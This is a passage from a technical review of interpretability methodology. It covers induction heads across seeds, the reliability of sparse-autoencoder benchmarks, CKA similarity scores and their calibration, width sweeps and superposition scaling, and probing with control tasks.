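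*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models trained with different seeds, but their positions in the model varied considerably. Comparing heads by position can therefore miss a function that two models share. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) instead compares heads by which tokens they attend to, a measure that means the same thing in every run.

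In *What Survives the Reset* (November 2026), Fittschen, Messner and colleagues tested whether the initial weights determine where induction heads form. They trained a 127-million-parameter model three times, starting all its layers from the same random weights. The seed changed only the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and the data order. They repeated this with layers already trained on English, on sequences of part-of-speech tags or on an artificial language of brackets. In the table, overlap is the number of induction heads found in both runs of a pair divided by the number found in either, averaged over pairs.

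| Initial layers | Induction heads common to all three runs | Different positions in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Trained on brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Trained on English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

When training started from random layers, no two of the three runs had an induction head in the same position. This is consistent with chance, since if each run's four heads fell at random among the 144 positions, there would be no overlap about 71% of the time. Three runs are enough to rule out a strong preference for certain positions but not a weak one.

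The other rows show that the position becomes fixed when induction heads first form. Training on English or part-of-speech tags had already produced induction heads, and they stayed in the same places during later training. Training on brackets had produced none, so each later run formed its own in new places. A small early advantage for one head may decide the position, because once that head does the job, a second one would add little.

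Fittschen and colleagues also wrote an induction circuit by hand into a randomly initialized model, without copying any trained weights. After training on 30 million words, this model predicted text as well as the one that had started from English. The benefit therefore came from the circuit's function, although they put the artificial heads in the same positions as the trained ones and did not test other positions.

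Induction heads change position between seeds, but finding them again in a new model takes little compute. Fittschen and colleagues ran each model on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured how much each head attended to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence.

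## Scoring sparse autoencoders when the true features are unknown

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. By contrast, they can look for an induction head in a new model because they know what an induction head does. Retraining an SAE shows whether its features recur, but not whether the model uses them. SAE designers therefore compare SAEs by proxy scores.

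The usual proxy for an SAE's quality is how well it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly, while explaining nothing. Their benchmark applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations on their own, did so slightly less well than similar designs but scored best on five of the eight measures. Whether that makes them better SAEs depends on whether the other measures are sound.

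### What SAEBench measures

Sparse probing tests whether a few SAE features capture a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. The evaluation picks the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear classifier on those features alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single feature captures most of the concept. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

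Automatic interpretation is the explanation score from the seed experiments, averaged over 1,000 features. RAVEL tests whether features allow precise edits. It replaces some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and puts the rebuilt activations back into the language model. If the SAE is good, the model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages the success of the edit ("cause") and the absence of side effects ("isolation").

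Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluation deletes the N features most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before),

where each A is an accuracy and A_ideal belongs to a classifier trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 62% to 74% and the ideal is 92%, SCR is 12/30, or 0.4.

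Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It deletes the N features most important to one class and calculates

TPP = (accuracy lost by that class's classifier) − (average accuracy lost by the others),

then averages over the classes. If the accountant classifier loses 20 points and the others lose 5, the result for accountants is 0.15.

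### Scoring one SAE five times

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, later audited six of its evaluations. In the first experiment, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took a public SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and ran each evaluation five times with different seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in score was noise from the evaluation itself. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs scored once each is

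2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.776 is the multiplier for 95% confidence when s comes from only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
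| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |

For TPP with N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. RAVEL's combined score is steady although both its components are noisy, so the components must move in opposite directions. Presumably a run that edits more aggressively succeeds more often but also causes more side effects.

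Suppose two SAEs score 0.74 and 0.72 on sparse probing with k = 1. The difference of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.035, and the 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.015 to 0.055. Two SAEs with the same true score would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time. A developer can't conclude that the first SAE is better, or that the two are equally good.

Scoring each SAE several times and averaging would lower the threshold. With R runs per SAE, Chanin's formula multiplies s by √(2/R) and by a second factor that also shrinks as R grows. The threshold falls to about 0.020 with three runs and 0.013 with five, so a difference that stayed at 0.02 over five runs would be reliable. (Chanin's text gives smaller thresholds for repeated runs than the formula does.) The threshold also depends on the SAE. For a narrower SAE on the same layer, s was 0.004 instead of 0.009, which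 makes the single-run threshold about 0.016.

Even a reliable difference would apply only to these two SAEs, because rescoring does not measure variation between training seeds.

### Following SAEs through training

Chanin's second experiment began with two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Chanin scored each SAE at 28 points during its training on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes and automatic interpretation all improved with training. SCR with N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose for all four SAEs when N was 10 or less, but fell for all four when N was 50 or more.

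Chanin treats a falling score as a sign that the measure is responding to something other than quality. That isn't certain, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve at both while spreading gender information over more features, so that deleting ten of them removes less of it. But whether TPP shows the same training run as improving or worsening also depends on N, and the measure's definition doesn't specify which N is right.

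The next test was closer to developers' usual practice of comparing small variations on one design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they sampled at each training step. Each variant had three seeds, and each of the 12 runs contributed nine checkpoints. Chanin then split the variance of every score into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance less than once in 1,000 trials. In the real scores, they did so for only seven of the 34 measures. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of features that are ever active, and the other three are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and the combined RAVEL score.

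| Measure | Variant (%) | Seed (%) | Checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27 | 8 | 65 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25 | 9 | 66 |
| RAVEL, combined | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Automatic interpretation | 16 | 11 | 72 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10 | 13 | 77 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5 | 71 | 24 |

RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treated all the checkpoints as independent, which is too lenient when seeds account for much of the variance. In an ordinary analysis of variance with the three seeds as replicates, RAVEL's F statistic is below 3, short of the roughly 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Both sae-probes measures are above 7.

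Nine measures, including sparse probing with k = 1 and SCR and TPP with N = 10, ranked a different variant best for each of the three seeds. If the winners were chosen at random, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 measures, so the results are what one would expect if many of the measures carried no information about the variants.

The reconstruction measures gave the most consistent rankings, and always put the variant with the fewest nested sizes first. But Matryoshka SAEs are designed to give up some reconstruction in the hope of getting cleaner features, so a measure can separate variants reliably and still rank the wrong one first.

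Retraining took much less time than scoring in this experiment. The 12 Matryoshka runs took about 36 hours on one GPU and the four longer runs about 48, while scoring all the checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours. Developers with enough compute to run the full benchmark can usually train a few more seeds.

### Testing the measures on known features

The third experiment used artificial activations with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate them as follows:

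1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. These are the true features.
2. For each sample, choose which features are active. The commonest has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
3. Arrange 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and features with the same parent exclude one another.
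4. Give each active feature a random strength and add up the directions.

About 34 features are active in an average sample. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features, fewer than the data has, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model does.

Two scores measure how closely an SAE's features match the true features. The direction score pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages their cosine similarities. The activation score checks whether each SAE feature is active on the same samples as the true feature it matches best. Chanin rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP with true features in place of professions and genders, and calculated their rank correlations with both scores across the 35 SAEs. Automatic interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language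 model, so Chanin could not include either.

| Measure | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with activation score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
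| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked the direction score fairly well. With single features and k = 16, however, the task was so easy that it did not separate the SAEs. Almost all of them were more than 99% accurate, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In the table, SCR with N = 10 also ranks imperfect SAEs roughly correctly, but it fails at the top of the quality range, which developers are trying to reach. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from 4,096 true features and their exact activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than it did.

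SCR's correlation with the direction score ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the synthetic data. This spread is weaker evidence than it looks because each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the two rankings are unrelated.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that each feature got another feature's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automatic interpretation barely changed, because these measures use only the encoder. The combined RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero. SCR can thus detect a badly broken SAE, even though it is unreliable for ranking working ones. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the measures that go beyond reconstruction, and recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to compare SAEs.

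### Freezing the encoder or decoder at random values

If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, preventing part of the SAE from learning should lower it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learned. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 features and about 160 active at once.

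| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Those figures come from two different restricted SAEs, the best one for each measure. No single restricted SAE matches the trained ones on every measure, and the fully frozen ones do much worse on reconstruction. The frozen decoder in the table also had an advantage, because its random directions followed the overall statistics of real activations.

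Across two designs and three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on sparse probing with k = 1, and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, some of the differences that were not significant may also be real. On automatic interpretation, the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88, close to the fully trained SAEs' 0.90, but only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7.

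The gaps are still small for such a drastic restriction. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the SAE with the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will correlate with any given profession by luck, and the evaluation selects the best of them. A near-tie on a measure therefore shows that a high score on it is poor evidence that the SAE learned the model's own features.

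A frozen SAE's good score is much weaker evidence about the trained SAE than about the measure. The trained SAE may have found real features that the measure is too crude to detect. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design report how far it outscores the frozen versions on each measure.

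The restricted SAEs had also learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any random starting direction, so the nearly frozen decoder could not have recovered it exactly. But the constraint allows a direction that adds 0.8 times its random start to 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to that start. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the true feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. The nearly frozen SAE could therefore contain diluted versions of many real features, which would explain its good RAVEL score without any fault in RAVEL. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to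 0.637, so even much greater dilution lowers both scores only slightly.

Karvonen and colleagues used Pythia-1B to extend Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random language models to more measures. Automatic interpretation again showed only a small difference, but sparse probing and SCR gave the trained model's SAEs much higher scores. TPP favoured the random model. The comparison is imperfect because classifiers were less accurate on the random model to begin with, which especially affects SCR and TPP. Still, sparse probing distinguished the trained model from the random one, even though it barely distinguished some trained SAEs from restricted ones.

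### Whether the synthetic results carry over

Researchers can compare SAE features directly with the true features only in synthetic data, so the case against SCR and TPP depends partly on how closely artificial features resemble real ones. As evidence of a resemblance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced five patterns that researchers had seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but had poor features. Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations also detected true features better than any SAE, with an F1 score of 0.97 against 0.88.

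Some of this evidence is circular. Researchers believe Matryoshka SAEs have good features in language models largely because of the SAEs' results on SAEBench, which includes SCR and TPP. If those two measures are unreliable, agreement with them does little to support the synthetic data that helped discredit them. The comparison with ordinary classifiers doesn't have this problem.

The data also represents every feature as a single direction. Some concepts in real models may occupy curves or other shapes, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list these limits, along with "unknown unknowns", and want their benchmark to complement tests on real models.

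Results can differ even on the same synthetic data. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on it with their own settings, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features worst of four designs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best of five. The two teams tested different sets of designs and defined recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over true features, comparing each with its closest SAE feature, while the direction score averages over matched pairs and ignores unmatched true features. When an SAE has room for only a quarter of the true features, the two definitions can favour different SAEs.

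Failures on synthetic data probably carry over to real models better than successes do. The data exactly meets the assumptions behind SAEs, so a measure that ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones has failed under favourable conditions. Using it on a real model would require a reason to expect it to work better there. Sparse probing passed on the same data, but its correlation of 0.87 could be much lower in a language model whose features are not single directions.

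## Comparing models of different widths with similarity scores

Interpretability researchers often study small models because they take little compute, and hope that the findings hold in larger ones. A width sweep partly tests this. Researchers train the same kind of network at several widths, such as 64, 128, 256 and 512 units per layer, with a few seeds at each, and check whether the finding persists as the layers get wider. Depth and training data stay fixed, so the sweep can't show whether the finding would hold with more layers or more data.

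Comparing models of different widths is easy when the finding is a number such as accuracy. Internal structure is harder to compare, because the units in a 64-unit layer don't naturally correspond to particular units in a 512-unit layer. Researchers therefore often use a similarity score, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The usual choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

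### How linear CKA works

To compute CKA, researchers run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. The matrix X has one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and Y does the same for the second. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the formula amounts to comparing two tables. Each table lists, for one network, the dot product between the activations on every pair of inputs. If both networks place lorries near buses and far from cats, the tables agree and the score is high.

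Rotating the activations, reordering the units or multiplying all activations by one constant doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Earlier scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also ignored this stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that ignores it gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many units as input examples, which makes such scores useless for very wide layers.

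They also tested the scores on ten image classifiers trained from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and the CCA-based scores did so at most 15.1% of the time. But on transformers trained for translation, the CCA-based scores did about as well as linear CKA.

### Width sweeps from 2019 and 2020

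Kornblith and colleagues then trained convolutional networks of different widths, ten at each width, and compared them on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. As width increased, the CKA between networks with different seeds approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. This suggested that wide networks converge on the same representation, so a finding about one wide network should hold for others.

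In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets up to ten times the standard width and up to 224 layers deep, with ten seeds per configuration. In wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. One direction accounted for most of the variance in these layers and stayed nearly the same across them. These blocks of layers differed greatly between seeds, while the layers outside them were fairly similar.

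The blocks also appeared in narrower networks when Nguyen and colleagues reduced the training data, so the blocks depend on a network's size relative to its dataset. A finding from a narrow network might therefore fail in a wider network trained on one dataset but hold at that same width on a larger dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups had indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their errors on individual images differed by much more than seed variation could explain. In a similar comparison on ImageNet, accuracy differed significantly on 419 of 1,000 classes, when chance would produce about 50.

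### Chance similarity between wide layers

CKA can rise with width even when two networks have nothing in common. For example, it rises with d when both layers have d units and every activation on each of n inputs is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

1. YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖² is therefore about n·d².
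2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, which add n²·d to the sum of squares. The other entries, roughly d² of them, have an expected square of n each and add n·d². So ‖XᵀX‖² is about n·d·(n + d), and the same holds for Y.
3. The denominator is then also about n·d·(n + d), and dividing gives CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

| Units per layer | 256 inputs | 1,024 inputs | 10,240 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
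| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

A width sweep on 1,024 inputs could thus show CKA rising from 0.2 to 0.8 between completely unrelated networks. The score is also inflated when the networks really are similar. In a comparable Gaussian example with n inputs and d units, if the score would be c with unlimited inputs, its expected value is about (nc + d)/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, 1,024 units and c = 0.25, that is 0.625.

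Nguyen and colleagues avoided this bias by using an unbiased estimator of the quantities in the formula, which they needed because they computed CKA on batches of only 256 images.

### Null calibration and the convergence of models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for almost any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s on the real data.
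2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times or more.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

In the Gaussian example, the average shuffled score is about 0.5. Using that average as τ turns 0.625 into 0.125/0.5, or 0.25, the true value. The actual threshold is slightly higher, so the method tends to underestimate similarity.

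Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search after each shuffle and calibrating against the highest score from each shuffle.

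Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of existing vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The widths d ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs n to eight times n, where d/(n + d) reaches 0.89.

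The table gives the correlation, across pairs, between each score and the language model's capability. Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Mutual nearest neighbours finds the ten inputs closest to each input in each model and measures the share that the two sets have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of width.

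| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The claim that more capable models agree more on which inputs are close together still holds after calibration. The evidence for convergence in overall geometry mostly disappears, and the models don't agree on how far apart neighbouring inputs are either. Gröger and colleagues say that calibrated CKA doesn't increase systematically with size. This is a better description of unbiased CKA than of ordinary CKA, whose remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so its trend before calibration probably came largely from picking the best pair of layers.

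The evidence also supports the weaker claim that vision and language models share some structure. All 204 pairs scored significantly higher on the real data than on shuffled data, under both CKA and nearest-neighbour scores. But these existing models differ in much more than size. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that whether similarities measured on one dataset hold on another depends more on a vision model's training objective than on its size or architecture.

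### Whether the 2019 result holds up

Kornblith and colleagues did not calibrate their width sweep, so chance similarity could have contributed to it. With 10,000 images, the chance score is low for a layer of a few hundred units, but a convolutional layer has a unit for every channel at every position in the image. An early layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid so has 65,536 units, for which d/(n + d) is 0.87. Chance similarity would be highest in early layers, where CKA levelled off soonest.

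However, that formula assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, and real ones don't. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the formula still holds approximately with d replaced by the effective dimension

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If one direction accounts for 20% of the variance, D is at most 25, and the chance score on 10,000 images is at most 0.0025. Kornblith and colleagues found that their networks had a few dominant directions and that these were mainly what the networks shared, so the actual chance score was probably low.

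For layers of unequal width, the chance score is the geometric mean of the two layers' own chance scores, so if chance dominated, a narrow network would look more like the widest network than like another narrow one. Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite, which is another sign that the rise in CKA with width was probably real for their networks, although a shuffle test would show how much of it remains after accounting for chance. The blocks that Nguyen and colleagues found are a better reason than chance not to generalise from this rise.

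### Changing the score without changing behaviour

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units with variance 1, and researchers record its activations on 10,000 inputs. They then add a unit that later layers ignore, and set it to c for a random half of the inputs and to 0 for the rest. The network's outputs do not change. With c = 10, about the length of a typical activation vector, the CKA between the old and new layers is 0.37. With c = 20 it is 0.10, and as c grows it falls to about 0.001.

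An extra unit can also make unrelated layers score as similar. Two unrelated layers of this kind have a CKA of about 0.01, but adding the same extra unit to both, with c = 20 on the same inputs, raises it to 0.99.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on neural networks in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They modified the representations in several layers until the CKA scores between those layers took values chosen in advance, while the networks' behaviour barely changed, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023).

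Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this. In the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues found, one direction accounted for most of the variance in the activations, so CKA mostly reflected that direction. When they removed it, the high similarity within the blocks almost disappeared. Deleting layers from the middle stage of these networks had little effect on accuracy, so a striking pattern in CKA can appear in layers that contribute little to performance.

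### Checking similarity against what networks do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging similarity scores by whether they track differences in function. They use the score under test to measure how far each representation in a set is from a reference. They also measure how much each differs from the reference in some function, such as linear probe accuracy, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.

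One test used different layers of BERT models trained with different seeds. Probe accuracy varies a lot between layers but little between seeds, so a good similarity score should do the same. Klabunde and colleagues report that Procrustes generally tracked functional differences better than CKA did across tests on BERT and ResNet models.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1. Deleting the 99 small directions removes about half of the total variance and could destroy most of the information a probe needs. The CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.995, because CKA in effect squares the variances. A similarity score based on Procrustes, which doesn't square them, falls to 0.71. Procrustes still needs calibration when widths differ, as its drop from 0.89 to 0.39 shows.

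Model stitching is a more direct test of function than a similarity score. Researchers feed the activations from the first part of one network into the second part of another through a small trainable layer, and keep both networks frozen. If the combined network works nearly as well as the second network did alone, the second network can use the first one's representation. The connecting layer can have different numbers of inputs and outputs, such as 64 and 512, so the method also works across widths. Stitching takes more compute than a similarity score because every pair of layers needs a new training run, though that run is much smaller than training a network.

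Stitching can also overstate similarity. Suppose one classifier recognises boats by their hulls and another by the water around them. A connecting layer trained on ordinary photographs can turn the signal for "hull" into the signal for "water", because both indicate a boat in those photographs. The combined network would do well on such photographs, even though the two classifiers would disagree about a boat on a trailer. Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks trained to use different visual cues could be compatible under stitching.

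Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, use artificial images to try to detect when two networks rely on different cues. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. If the second network relies on other cues, it may respond differently to the two images. They then train a layer connecting the two networks to reproduce the second network's own responses to the artificial images, and test it on real photographs. Networks that relied on different cues looked much less alike under this test. Ordinary networks also looked much less like networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs, although earlier stitching studies had found the two kinds similar.

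Athanasiadis and colleagues judge their method mainly by whether its results match intuition, since nobody knows the correct similarity values. Their experiments used only one architecture, ResNet-18, so they don't show how the test behaves as width changes.

### A width sweep with a numerical prediction

A width sweep is more informative when a theory predicts how a quantity should change with width. One such theory concerns superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

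Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy model that compresses a list x of n features into m dimensions and reconstructs it:

y = ReLU(W Wᵀ x + b).

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, b is a list of constants, and row i of W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The loss is the squared error ‖y − x‖². When only feature j is active, the output for feature i includes an unwanted term Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which adds roughly (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the loss. For random unit vectors in m dimensions, this square averages 1/m. If overlap causes most of the loss, doubling the width should halve the loss.

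In one sweep, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of features at 1,000 and trained models with 10 to 100 dimensions. They set the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α. They also changed the weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights, to control how many features the model represented. This let them vary the supposed cause as well as the width.

| Superposition | What the model represents | How the loss falls with width m |
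|---|---|---|
| Strong | All features, with overlap | About 1/m, or faster if α is above 1.5 |
| Weak | Only the commonest features | About 1/m^(α − 1), if α is above 1 |

These results support the theory well within the toy model. For real language models, Liu and colleagues used four existing families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

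where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size and can differ between model families and test datasets. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then reduce the size-dependent part of the loss by 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts, although 1 is more than two standard errors from the estimate.

Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of width. For Chinchilla, another family of language models, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters grows with width m as m^2.52. The parameter count is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, so depth must grow as about m^0.52, and a model twice as wide has about 43% more layers. The fitted exponent includes the benefit of those layers. Liu and colleagues argue that developers roughly balance width and depth, so that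 both parts of the loss fall at a similar rate. That is plausible, but it cannot be checked with models whose width and depth vary together. The families also differ in training data, and the constant L₀ corrects only for differences that are the same at every width.

Even an exponent of exactly 1 would not establish the cause, because weak superposition with α = 2 also gives a loss proportional to 1/m in the toy model. Liu and colleagues found that α is close to 1 for words and word parts. This counts against weak superposition if those are the relevant features, but nobody knows the frequencies of a model's more abstract features. They also found that the squared overlaps between directions in the models' output layers fall roughly as 1/m, but this adds little evidence because random directions would do the same.

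Researchers could run a controlled test by training language models at perhaps five widths with three seeds each, keeping the depth, data and number of training steps fixed. They would have to tune the learning rate separately at each width, since a poorly tuned wide model would distort the curve. They could then repeat the 15 runs with training settings that weaken superposition. If overlap causes the loss to fall as 1/m, the exponent should change in the repeated runs.

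## Predicting training outcomes from probes and gradient norms

A scaling law, such as the one for width, predicts the outcome of training from a model's size. Researchers also try to predict it from measurements of the model taken before training or early in it. Two popular methods are to use linear probes, which estimate a property from the model's activations, and to measure the size of the gradient.

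Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a chatbot to give simpler answers to children. Three claims about the chatbot are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- The activations contain information about whether the user is a child. A probe can test this.
- The chatbot uses that information. The developer can test this by changing the relevant part of the activations and checking whether the answers change.
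- After fine-tuning, the chatbot will rely on the user's age. Children in the training data may also write shorter messages, so the chatbot could learn to simplify its answers to anyone who writes briefly. Testing this means fine-tuning the chatbot and then trying it on adults who write short messages.

### Control tasks

A probe trains on labelled examples, so a powerful one may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task that randomly assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs and keep it everywhere. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

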